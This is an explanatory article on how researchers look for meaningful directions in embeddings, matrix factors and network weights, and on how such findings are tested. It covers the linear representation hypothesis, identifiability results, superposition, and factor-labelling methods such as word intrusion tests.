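# Finding meaningful dimensions in hidden representations: how embeddings, matrix factors and network weights are searched for semantics, and how the findings are tested

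## What it means for a hidden dimension to order inputs by a property

A language model first turns each word into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a film recommender uses a shorter list for each film and each viewer. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts well, but nobody specifies what any of them should stand for. Even so, researchers often find that a property people can name, such as size, danger, genre or year of birth, matches position along some line through the space of lists. For example, small animals may lie towards one end of a line and large ones towards the other.

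The idea became widely known through word embeddings of the early 2010s, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". It is now called the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that models store properties as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

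### Positions along a line

A vector is a list of numbers, and a representation is the vector a model uses to stand for an input at some point in its computation. Each position in the list corresponds to an axis. If the list has two numbers, for example, (3, 0) lies three steps along the first axis and none along the second. A direction is any line through the space these axes form, and most directions combine many axes. "Dimension" is used loosely for either an axis or a direction along which inputs are ordered.

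Suppose a model stores "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (4, 5). The vector from "small" to "large" is (4 − 1, 5 − 1) = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the vector by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the unit vector, which points the same way and has length one. We find how far along this direction an animal sits by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the unit vector and adding the results. This sum, called a dot product, is the animal's projection onto the direction.

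| Animal | Vector | Working | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (3, 0) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 | 1.8 |
| Dog | (1, 3) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 | 3.0 |
| Horse | (6, 2) | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 | 5.2 |

The two axes together give the right order, but neither does alone. The first puts the dog below the mouse, and the second puts the horse below the dog.

Three animals are weak evidence, though. In this plane, one in eight randomly chosen directions would put them in the correct order. With at least as many axes as animals, some direction will almost always produce any given order. The example is still modest evidence because the direction came from the words "small" and "large", not from a search over the animals.

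A projection also discards information. The horse's vector splits into a part along the size direction, (3.12, 4.16), and a remainder at right angles to it, (2.88, −2.16), which may hold anything else the model stores about horses. Some properties need a plane instead of a single direction. Lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents are called subspaces when they pass through the origin, and each contains every weighted sum of the directions that define it.

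So far, the arrow from "small" to "large" has served both as the direction to move from one word to the other and as a ruler for measuring size. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these are different mathematical objects, which respond differently to a change of axes. If every second coordinate is multiplied by ten, "small" moves to (1, 10) and "large" to (4, 50). The arrow between them then points almost straight up the second axis, and measuring the animals against it puts them in the order mouse, horse, dog. The correct ruler is now (0.6, 0.08), which gives 1.8, 3.0 and 5.2 as before but no longer points from one word to the other. Rotating the axes without stretching them keeps the arrow and ruler pointing the same way, although it changes what each axis measures. In many models such a rotation leaves all predictions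 unchanged, which is known as rotation ambiguity.

### Where the vectors are

Most current language models are transformers, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes step by step. A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number; "cat" might become 1777. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector assigned to an item so that related items tend to lie near one another. A stack of layers then transforms the vector. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. A final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

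Each layer adds its output to a running vector that starts as the token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. A word starts with the same vector in every sentence, but its vectors after later layers depend on the context, so "bank" can have different vectors in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Many people call these later vectors embeddings too. Elhage and colleagues avoid this, partly because they think the stream at one token often keeps whole subspaces for information about other tokens. Anyone who finds a size direction at the word "horse" therefore has to check whether it represents the size of the horse or of something else in the sentence.

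Recommender systems are a simpler example. Take a large table R of ratings, with a row for each film and a column for each viewer. Matrix factorisation approximates it by the product of two thin tables, R ≈ AB, where A has a row of a few numbers for each film and B has a column of equally many for each viewer. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, is a factor. If a film's row is (2, 0.5) and a viewer's column is (1.5, 2), the predicted rating is their dot product, 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 stars. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the usual method, in which an algorithm finds these numbers by minimising the squared gap between predicted and known ratings, plus a penalty on long vectors. The engineer chooses the number of factors but not what they represent. The quantity being minimised has no term for comedy or release year, and Castells and Jannach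 warn that the factors usually make no sense on inspection.

A direction in the space of factors still gives every film a score. The lists of scores produced by all possible directions and scales make up the column space of A, which is the set of all weighted sums of A's columns. If the three animals are the rows of a table, the table's column space is a plane in the three-dimensional space of all possible score lists, and the list (1.8, 3.0, 5.2) is one point on that plane. For 10,000 films and 50 factors, the column space has at most 50 dimensions in a space of 10,000, so most properties one could invent for films lie far from it. If release year lies close to it, we have learned something about how people rate films.

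The remaining place to look is the weights, which training fixes for all inputs, whereas activations are computed for a particular input. A layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which amounts to taking a dot product with each of the matrix's rows. Each row is therefore a direction, and one can study it without running the model. Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer with no layers, which only looks up an embedding and converts it straight into scores. Multiplying the two matrices involved gives a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, which can at best record how likely one token is to follow another. In larger models the same product is one term among many, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". This is again a big table built from two thin ones. Many early word embeddings also amount to factorisations of a table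 of word statistics, so arguments about factors often carry over to embeddings.

### Readable, carried by one dimension, used

"The model has a size dimension" can mean that an object's size can be worked out from its vector. It can also mean that one dimension carries size, so a single projection is enough to recover it. Or it can mean that the model uses that dimension, so its output depends on where an input falls along it. People easily confuse these claims, but the first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

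Readability comes in degrees. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists speak of representation, and distinguishes information that is merely present from information in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, but a weighted sum of those signals cannot extract it, so the brain has to process them further. In machine learning, "readable" normally means readable by such a weighted sum, usually one that a researcher has trained for the purpose, called a probe. How readable a property is also depends on how it is worded. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99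 per cent. They conclude that a claim of this sort can be tested only once it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the set of inputs.

A property can be fully readable from a hidden representation even if no single direction orders inputs by it. Days of the week are the standard example. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days in a circle, which requires two dimensions. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, used the circle to do arithmetic with weekdays. Engels and colleagues also thought that the circle reflected time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this directly and found something closer to seven separate states. Moving a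 representation around the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps, and neither times of day nor ordinary text produced representations that filled the gaps between days.

Size words fit a straight line better than months do. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) found that the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B places size words in a fairly tight order, with words like "tiny" at one extreme and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other, while the positions of the months correlate only weakly with calendar order (0.41). Inputs can also lie along a curve that is neither a straight line nor a circle. A single number gives the position on such a curve, but if the curve bends through many axes, there may be no straight direction from which that number can be read correctly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar,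 2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in three models. It found one-dimensional curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated or incoherent shapes where the model had to gather information from elsewhere in the text.

Whether the model uses a direction is a separate question, and a very small model shows this most clearly. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to read numbers between 1 and 1,000 and report, at every step, the largest so far. The model has to compare the numbers and then name the largest. One direction in its 128-dimensional embeddings put the numbers almost perfectly in order. They then moved one number in a sequence to the position of a larger "donor" number along that direction,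 leaving the rest of its vector unchanged. At 40 per cent of the positions where a later number bigger than the original should have replaced it, the model failed to switch, but it misnamed the original as the donor less than 1 per cent of the time. When they instead swapped everything except that direction, the model gave the wrong name at 92 per cent of positions, and the comparison shifted at under 3 per cent.

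So comparison relies on the direction and naming relies on what is left over. There is a neat reason why naming could not run on the direction alone in this model. Suppose number *i* sat at a positive distance *aᵢ* along a single direction *p* from the origin. Its score for each possible answer *j* would be *aᵢ* times the dot product of *p* with the vector for *j*. Changing *i* rescales all the scores by the same positive factor, and the same answer wins every time. (A readout that adds a constant to each score escapes this argument.)

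Hindupur and colleagues also trained a probe to read the number's value, and it was very accurate, with an R² of 0.981, where 1 is perfect. Yet the probe's direction lay about 78 degrees away from the direction that comparison relies on, so anyone relying on the probe alone would have chosen the wrong direction for the property. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that this separation can arise, not that it is common in deep networks, but there are similar findings in larger models. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) report a direction in Llama-2-7B that predicts people's birth years well, but changing it has no effect on the model's answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the broader category a word belongs to can be read from all four models tested, but that in Qwen3 14B the directions found only weakly control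 the words the model predicts.

Adding a vector along the size direction at one layer doesn't guarantee that the model will output a larger animal, so researchers have to test the effect. The added vector stays in the residual stream's sum, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer responds non-linearly to the altered stream, so what those layers add changes too.

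Different claims therefore need different evidence. A probe that takes the whole vector as input tests whether a property can be read from the representation. Applying a probe to one projection, or comparing that projection with human ratings, tests whether that dimension carries the property, and looking at the inputs at its two ends can suggest a name for it. Interventions, in which a researcher changes the representation and observes the output, test whether the model uses what was changed. Weights give indirect evidence of use by showing which directions a layer can read. Mathematical proof can establish in advance whether a model's predictions determine an individual axis, and tests on new data show whether any of these findings holds beyond the inputs that produced it.

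## What mathematics says about when a single dimension can have a meaning

Training selects a model for its predictions. If several sets of axes give identical predictions, those predictions give no basis for choosing the set that people would find meaningful. Many models have infinitely many such sets, and one can prove this without any data.

### Identical predictions from different axes

For matrix factorisation the proof takes one line. Let the predicted ratings be AB, with a row of A for each film and a column of B for each viewer. Let M be any invertible square matrix, which means that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

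AB = (AM)(M⁻¹B).

Replacing the film matrix A by AM and B by M⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every predicted rating unchanged, although each column of AM is a new mixture of the columns of A. When no factor is redundant, two factorisations can give the same table only in this way, because their film matrices have the same column space and so some M turns one into the other. The predictions therefore determine the column space of A but not its individual columns.

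Suppose that weights *w* combine the columns of A into a list of release years. The weights M⁻¹*w* then combine the columns of AM into the same list, so release year lies along some direction in both versions, but it may be a single factor, such as factor 17, in only one of them.

The same holds for latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. All three fit a table of word statistics through a product of two matrices, so any M is allowed. M can change the angles between word vectors, which people commonly use to measure how similar two words are. Carrington and colleagues stretched and shrank the 300 axes of a word2vec embedding to make its similarities agree better with human judgements of 353 word pairs. The rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.797, with no change in how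 well the model fitted its training text. They tuned 300 numbers on the same 353 pairs that they scored, so the new embedding may be no better on other words. But the original score still depended partly on which of many equally good solutions the training run had reached.

In recommender systems, the usual penalty on long vectors, the sum of all squared coordinates, removes some of this freedom. For example, with a comedy at (2, 0), a thriller at (0, 2) and a viewer at (1, 3), we can rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees, or double the films' first coordinate and halve the viewer's.

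| | Original | Turned by 45° | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (4, 0) |
| Thriller | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 2) |
| Viewer | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) | (0.5, 3) |
| Predicted ratings | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 18 | 29.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The penalty is different for the stretched version than for the original, but it is the same for the turned version, because turning a vector doesn't change its length. In general, no rotation or reflection changes the penalty. With 50 factors, that still leaves 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 angles that one can choose freely.

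One would naturally name the original axes "comedy" and "thriller". After the rotation, the horizontal axis contrasts the comedy with the thriller, and the vertical axis measures what they share. Both descriptions sound sensible, and no rating could decide between them. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the same result for embeddings of categories in a prediction model and concludes that one should interpret the relationships among the vectors, not the coordinate values. Distances and angles between films are safe to interpret here because rotation preserves them.

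### What can fix the axes

Singling out one set of axes requires an extra assumption. The usual choice is to order the axes by variance, as the singular value decomposition (SVD) does. SVD rewrites the table using columns at right angles to each other. The first column accounts for as much of the table as a single factor can, the next for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The result is unique, apart from the signs, if no two axes account for equal amounts. In the film example the axes tie, because the films' squared coordinates add up to 4 on each axis, both before and after the turn.

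Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, illustrate the problem with simple shapes. If the inputs form a long rectangle, they vary most along its long side, and that direction gives an axis. A square has the same variance in every direction, so variance can't identify its sides. Statistical independence can, because a point's position on one axis gives no information about its position on the other only when the axes are parallel to the sides. A circle has no special directions. The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution behaves like the circle, which is why independent component analysis, the standard method based on independence, requires that at most one of the underlying components be Gaussian. It also requires the components to be independent, and many properties that people care about aren't. For example, large animals tend to be heavy.

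Repeating the calculation is a poor test of whether differences in variance determine the axes. Computed variances are almost never exactly equal, so software can return the same arbitrary rotation every time, as Kanavati and colleagues note. When the variances clearly differ, the SVD axes are unique, but they may not be meaningful. For example, if big budgets and special effects usually occur together in films, the axis of greatest variance will probably combine them.

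Another option is to forbid negative numbers, so that factors can only add to a rating. This rules out the 45-degree turn, which gives the thriller a coordinate of −1.41. It doesn't always determine the axes, though. Placing the comedy at (2, 0), the thriller at (2, 2) and the viewer at (1, 2) also gives ratings of 2 and 6 without negative numbers, but now the thriller seems to be half comedy. It would help to have, for each factor, a "pure" film that has only that factor and a "pure" viewer who responds only to it. The pure films force every entry of M to be non-negative, and the pure viewers do the same for M⁻¹. The only matrices that satisfy both conditions reorder or rescale the axes.

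Sparsity is the assumption that each input has only a few of the underlying properties. A penalty on the sum of absolute values encourages sparsity. This sum is 8 in the original example and 9.9 after the turn. Yao and colleagues note that only reordering the axes and changing their signs always leave such a penalty unchanged. Sparse autoencoders, which search a network's activations for directions without using labels, rely on sparsity. The assumption is plausible for a property like "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", but harder to defend for size, which every animal has.

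A neural network's computation can also fix its axes. Many networks apply a function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU changes (2, −1) to (2, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (2.12, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) again. The rotation changes what the network computes, so the neurons' axes are no longer arbitrary. We can still reorder neurons, or scale up a ReLU neuron's input and scale down its output by the same factor, without changing what the network computes. Reading a meaning from each neuron also requires assuming that training has given it a single property, which is an empirical question.

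The remaining freedom therefore depends on where in the network one looks. Nothing in a transformer applies such a function directly to the coordinates of the residual stream, so, apart from details of normalisation, one can rotate all its axes and adjust the weights to match. Attention allows even more freedom. It takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, so one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix if one transforms the keys to compensate. (Some methods of encoding word positions reduce this freedom without removing it.) Yao and colleagues note that, as a result, KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens based on the angles between their keys, can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

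### What the outputs determine about the last layer

A deep network might seem to have far more freedom than a matrix factorisation, since it can bend its inputs in complicated ways before the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, the last layer has no more freedom than the factors do. Their result covers models that turn an input *x* into a vector *f(x)*, give each possible answer *y* a vector *g(y)*, and compute probabilities as

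p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y′*. Most language models have this form, with *f(x)* as the final hidden vector and *y* as the next token.

The proof compares two answers, *a* and *b*. The sum is the same for both and cancels when we divide their probabilities, which leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

Each pair of answers thus gives one linear equation for *f(x)*. If *f(x)* has *m* coordinates, *m* equations determine it, as long as none of the difference vectors *g(a) − g(b)* is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. If two models always assign the same probabilities, the left-hand sides of their equations are equal. If both models also satisfy the condition for the same pairs, we can solve for one hidden vector in terms of the other and get *f′(x)* = A*f(x)*,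 with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

The condition requires at least *m* + 1 possible answers. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates meets this requirement, but an image classifier with 10 classes and 512 coordinates doesn't. Where the condition holds, any property that a linear probe can read from one model's last layer can be read equally well from the other's by a probe with different weights. The individual axes, lengths and angles can still differ between the two models.

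*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of coordinates. The outputs then determine only the part of the hidden vector that affects the predictions, and only up to an invertible linear map. For example, if the hidden space has three dimensions and all the differences between output vectors lie in a plane, the hidden vector's coordinate perpendicular to that plane affects no prediction. Two models could therefore agree on every prediction even if that coordinate clearly tracked size in one and was noise in the other.

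Marconato and colleagues proved that, within the part of the representation that affects predictions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. For example, suppose a model reads a passage followed by "Is the text written in English?", and a linear probe on the vector for the passage alone can recover the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Then the same is true of every model with identical outputs, provided that the directions involved lie in the part that affects predictions.

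They also explain when the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the relevant subspace, this happens exactly when the log of the probability ratio between "easy" and "easiest" is, in every context, a fixed multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest". So this kind of parallelism is a regularity in the model's predictions. But researchers also find parallel steps when they plot the whole vectors, even though the theorem would allow large distortions there. Marconato and colleagues infer that something else, perhaps the training method or the architecture, keeps the distortions small. Their theorem doesn't explain why models have linear structure.

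All of this assumes that the outputs are exactly equal, which never happens in practice. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models with nearly equal outputs can still have very different representations. In one example, the answers' vectors point in different directions, and the inputs for each answer are clustered around its vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. If the answer vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same answer and differ only in how they rank the very unlikely ones. As Nielsen and colleagues lengthened these vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two representations, which would be 1 if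 a linear map connected them, never rose above 0.001.

They saw similar reordering in real networks they trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, using two-dimensional representations. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a correlation of only 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. The stronger claim rests on the construction, because the two networks' output probabilities were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1.

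Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between outputs, which includes variation in the log probabilities of even unlikely answers. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2*m*ε, where *m* is the number of coordinates. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so with 1,000 coordinates ε would have to be below 0.0005. In small synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer on both measures, which offers some hope for large models. No comparable theorem covers the middle layers, where most researchers look for meaningful directions.

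### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

These theorems concern which linear properties different models share, whereas the linear representation hypothesis concerns which properties are linear at all. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, on which they represent some features that way. ("Feature" here means roughly any property of the input that the network represents.) Circular and other curved representations count against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the feature offered as a counterexample.

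Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a more precise version in 2024, which Lee and colleagues discuss at length. Park and colleagues claimed that the differences for all pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. To connect the probe with the vector, they replaced the ordinary dot product with a different inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number.

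In the stretched size example from the previous section, the arrow was (3, 40) and the correct ruler was (0.6, 0.08). If we count the second coordinate at one hundredth of its usual weight, the arrow acts like (3, 0.4). That is five times the ruler, so the arrow puts the animals in the right order.

Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" is meant to do this for a language model's concepts. It places concepts that can vary independently, such as the gender of a noun and the language it is in, at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't change the measurement of the other. Their practical choice is

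⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, directions for gender, translation and other concepts did come out close to right angles under this rule. But random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and Golechha and colleagues have shown that this kind of rescaling can produce the same pattern without any conceptual structure. The right angles are therefore weak evidence that the model has organised its concepts in this way.

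The causal inner product also applies only to the last layer, because its definition uses the output vectors. Experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and interventions worked best at layer 15, and they list why theory and experiment differ here as an open problem.

### More features than axes

If a layer has 4,000 axes, at most 4,000 directions can all be at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, is that networks store many more features than this by letting the directions overlap. Each active feature adds its own direction, multiplied by the feature's strength, to the activation vector.

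Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, at strength 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projection onto each of the others is −0.5, so the active feature can be identified. When all three are active at strength 1, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when none is active. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

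Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many axes a model needs to store its features. They distinguish the idea that activations are sums of feature directions from the often conflated idea that a linear probe can read each feature back. Suppose there are *n* possible features, and any *k* can be active together. Older results show that a number of axes proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough if any method of reading is allowed. For linear probes, they proved that the number must grow at least as fast as (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*), and that growth proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough.

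The number of axes needed thus grows slowly with the number of possible features but quickly with the number active at once. The proof of the upper limit uses random directions. By its formula, about 22,700 axes are enough for a million on-or-off features with ten active at a time, if every probe's error must stay below one half. Adding a second million features requires only about 1,100 more axes, whereas allowing 20 active features instead of 10 quadruples the requirement. These figures are enough for every possible combination of features, so a real model, whose features occur in regular patterns, might need fewer axes.

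A probe can also read a feature linearly without pointing in the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both perfectly, since each probe is at right angles to the other feature's stored direction. But adding the "cat" probe to the activation to make the text more about cats lowers the "happy" reading by 1. Garg and colleagues constructed extreme cases in which every feature's probe is nearly at right angles to its own stored direction, and all the stored directions point in nearly the same direction. This can't happen if the probes and stored directions all have lengths close to 1 and the reading errors are small.

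### What a claim about a direction has to specify

Because so much depends on these details, some researchers doubt that the linear representation hypothesis is a single hypothesis. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, property and set of inputs. Under their proposed definition, a feature is linearly represented in that setting if some linear probe predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Anyone who claims that the model also uses the feature must name an intervention and the change in output it should produce.

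GloVe embeddings reportedly solved 75 per cent of one set of word analogies but under 30 per cent of a larger and more varied set. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives. Relations tended to be linear when their word pairs often occurred together in the training data.

Yao and colleagues add that researchers making a claim must specify which representations they count as the same. If they count representations related by any invertible linear map as the same, they can still say that a property is linearly readable or that it occupies a two-dimensional subspace. To say that two directions are at right angles, they have to exclude maps that stretch some directions more than others. To say how far a vector moves an activation, they also have to fix the overall scale. Researchers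 sometimes switch between these standards within one study. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found a vector connected with a model's refusal of harmful requests. Its length mattered when they added it to activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed the component along it. They reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction, which Yao and colleagues consider a stronger conclusion than either experiment supports.

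Yao and colleagues accept that the angles inside one trained set of weights are facts about that model, whether or not another version could have had different ones. But they argue that anyone who wants to attribute such angles to more than a single training run has to train the model again from different starting points and check that the angles stay the same.

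## Naming a dimension from the inputs at its two ends

The oldest way to find out what a dimension means is to compare the inputs at its two ends. One sorts all the inputs by their value on one coordinate, say the 17th, reads the ten highest and the ten lowest, and writes down what separates the two groups. If "goalkeeper", "league" and "stadium" are at one end and "ballot", "senate" and "treaty" at the other, the label might be "sport versus politics". This method needs no labelled data or further training. Most objections to it start from the fact that it produces a label for almost any axis, even an arbitrary one.

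### From document search to the Netflix Prize

Latent semantic analysis produced some of the first factors of this kind for text. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each document, and approximates it with about 100 factors from a singular value decomposition. The aim was to improve search, so that a query for "car" would also find documents that say only "automobile". The two words get similar vectors because they occur with similar words. By "semantic structure", Deerwester and colleagues meant only the correlations in how words appear across documents, so the method's name should not be read as a claim that the factors have meanings.

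Researchers at first judged the method by whether it matched people's results on standardised tests or their intuitions about synonyms, as Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) recount in *Reading Tea Leaves*. Few examined the factors themselves.

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to improve its rating predictions by 10 per cent, and released more than 100 million ratings of over 17,000 films. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) factorised these ratings and described each of the first two factors by the films at its two ends.

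| Factor | Films at one end | Films at the other end | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason* | *Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck* | From lowbrow comedy and horror for a male or adolescent audience to serious drama or comedy with strong female leads |
| Second | *Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride* | *Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees* | From mainstream and formulaic to independent and quirky |

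The labels also seem to combine well. *Kill Bill* and *Natural Born Killers*, both arty and violent, lie where "lowbrow" meets "independent", and *The Sound of Music* lies where "serious with female leads" meets "mainstream". But Koren and colleagues could see the whole plot when they chose the labels, so these films don't provide a separate test of them. The plot also shows only about 30 selected films.

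Some of their readings show how easily this procedure lets one explain a film's position. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* lie side by side, although one is a romantic comedy and the other a drama about a newspaper owner. Koren and colleagues explained that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors, and added that the third factor separates them. *The Wizard of Oz* lies in the middle, which they took to mean that it appeals to everyone. However, when a film's values on both factors are near zero, those factors hardly change its predicted rating from viewer to viewer. If the model stores each film's average rating separately, a film that bored everyone equally would also lie in the middle.

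Takács, Pilászy and colleagues (2009) also labelled factors from the Netflix data, using names such as "Legendary", "Typical for men", "Romantic" and "NOT Monty Python". The last could equally have been "Monty Python", since reversing a factor's sign for both films and viewers changes no prediction. The label also seems hard to disprove, because it fits every film not made by Monty Python.

### Four objections

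Selke and Balke (2011), in *Extracting Features from Ratings*, considered such labels anecdotal. A more systematic study would ask many people to label the same factors and measure how far they agree or how long they take. Selke and Balke thought, for four reasons, that even careful study design could not fix the problems with this approach.

Factor models usually have between 10 and 100 dimensions, which is too many to take in at once, even with good graphics. A description of two factors therefore tells us little about the rest. Selke and Balke proposed that people describe the films without looking at the coordinates, and that an algorithm relate the descriptions to the coordinates, as a probe does. Language models can now also label every neuron in a network, which removes the labour, but the labels may be wrong.

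Hindsight bias is the strongest objection to the Netflix labels. Given enough time, people can find a fitting label for almost any list of films, and Selke and Balke suspected that "NOT Monty Python" arose this way. The remedy is to collect the descriptions before anyone has seen the factors. Ratings of size or danger from an earlier psychology experiment qualify, as do the genres in a film database, which Selke and Balke tried to predict from the factors.

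Free labels also vary from person to person. If one person writes "lowbrow" and another writes "for teenagers", we can't tell whether they saw the same thing. Selke and Balke recommended an established vocabulary, such as the genres, styles and moods used by the website allmusic. Another option is to avoid labels and give people a task that has a right answer.

Their remaining objection was rotation ambiguity, which they thought made labelling the axes "a hopeless undertaking". They therefore converted every solution to the axes given by the singular value decomposition. They ran each factorisation at least three times from different random starting points, and the converted results hardly differed. Other people can therefore reproduce the axes that the labels refer to. These axes can still mix several properties, which later methods try to avoid with constraints such as non-negativity.

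### Finding the word that does not belong

The word intrusion test replaces labelling with a task that people can get wrong. Suppose the five words with the highest values on a dimension are "violin", "cello", "flute", "trumpet" and "harp". The experimenter adds "invoice", shuffles the six words and asks which one doesn't belong. Nearly everyone will pick "invoice". If the top five were "violin", "gravel", "Tuesday", "purple" and "tax", people would have to guess, and about one in six would be right. The score is the share of people who pick the added word.

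Chang and colleagues devised the test for topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities over the vocabulary. A word's probability in a document is its probability in each topic times that topic's share of the document, summed over all topics. This is again a product of two thin tables, but the tables contain no negative numbers, so only the high end of each topic is worth reading.

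For each item, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The added word had to be probable in another topic because a rare word would stand out even in a meaningless list. They left out proper nouns because early versions of the test had required too much general knowledge. They fitted three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each item.

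The models' average scores ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, far above the one in six expected from guessing. So most topics were coherent, but some that looked coherent failed the test. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Someone naming it by eye would probably write "politics" and overlook "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's top words for the topic, so at most one worker found the real intruder.

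The correlated topic model, which lets topics tend to occur together, was usually best at predicting unseen documents, but its topics scored worst with the workers. Chang and colleagues concluded that models often become less readable as their predictive accuracy improves. They also suggested a less worrying explanation, which is that an intruder taken from a closely related topic may fit quite well, so the model scores lower for capturing a true relationship between topics.

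They tested the link between topics and documents in a similar way. Workers saw the title and opening sentences of an article with four topics, three the model had assigned to it and one it hadn't, and looked for the odd one out. Finding it was easy for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues applied word intrusion to word embeddings. People found intruders much more easily on the axes of non-negative sparse embeddings than on those of a singular value decomposition, which suggests that the constraints make the axes easier to interpret as well as unique.

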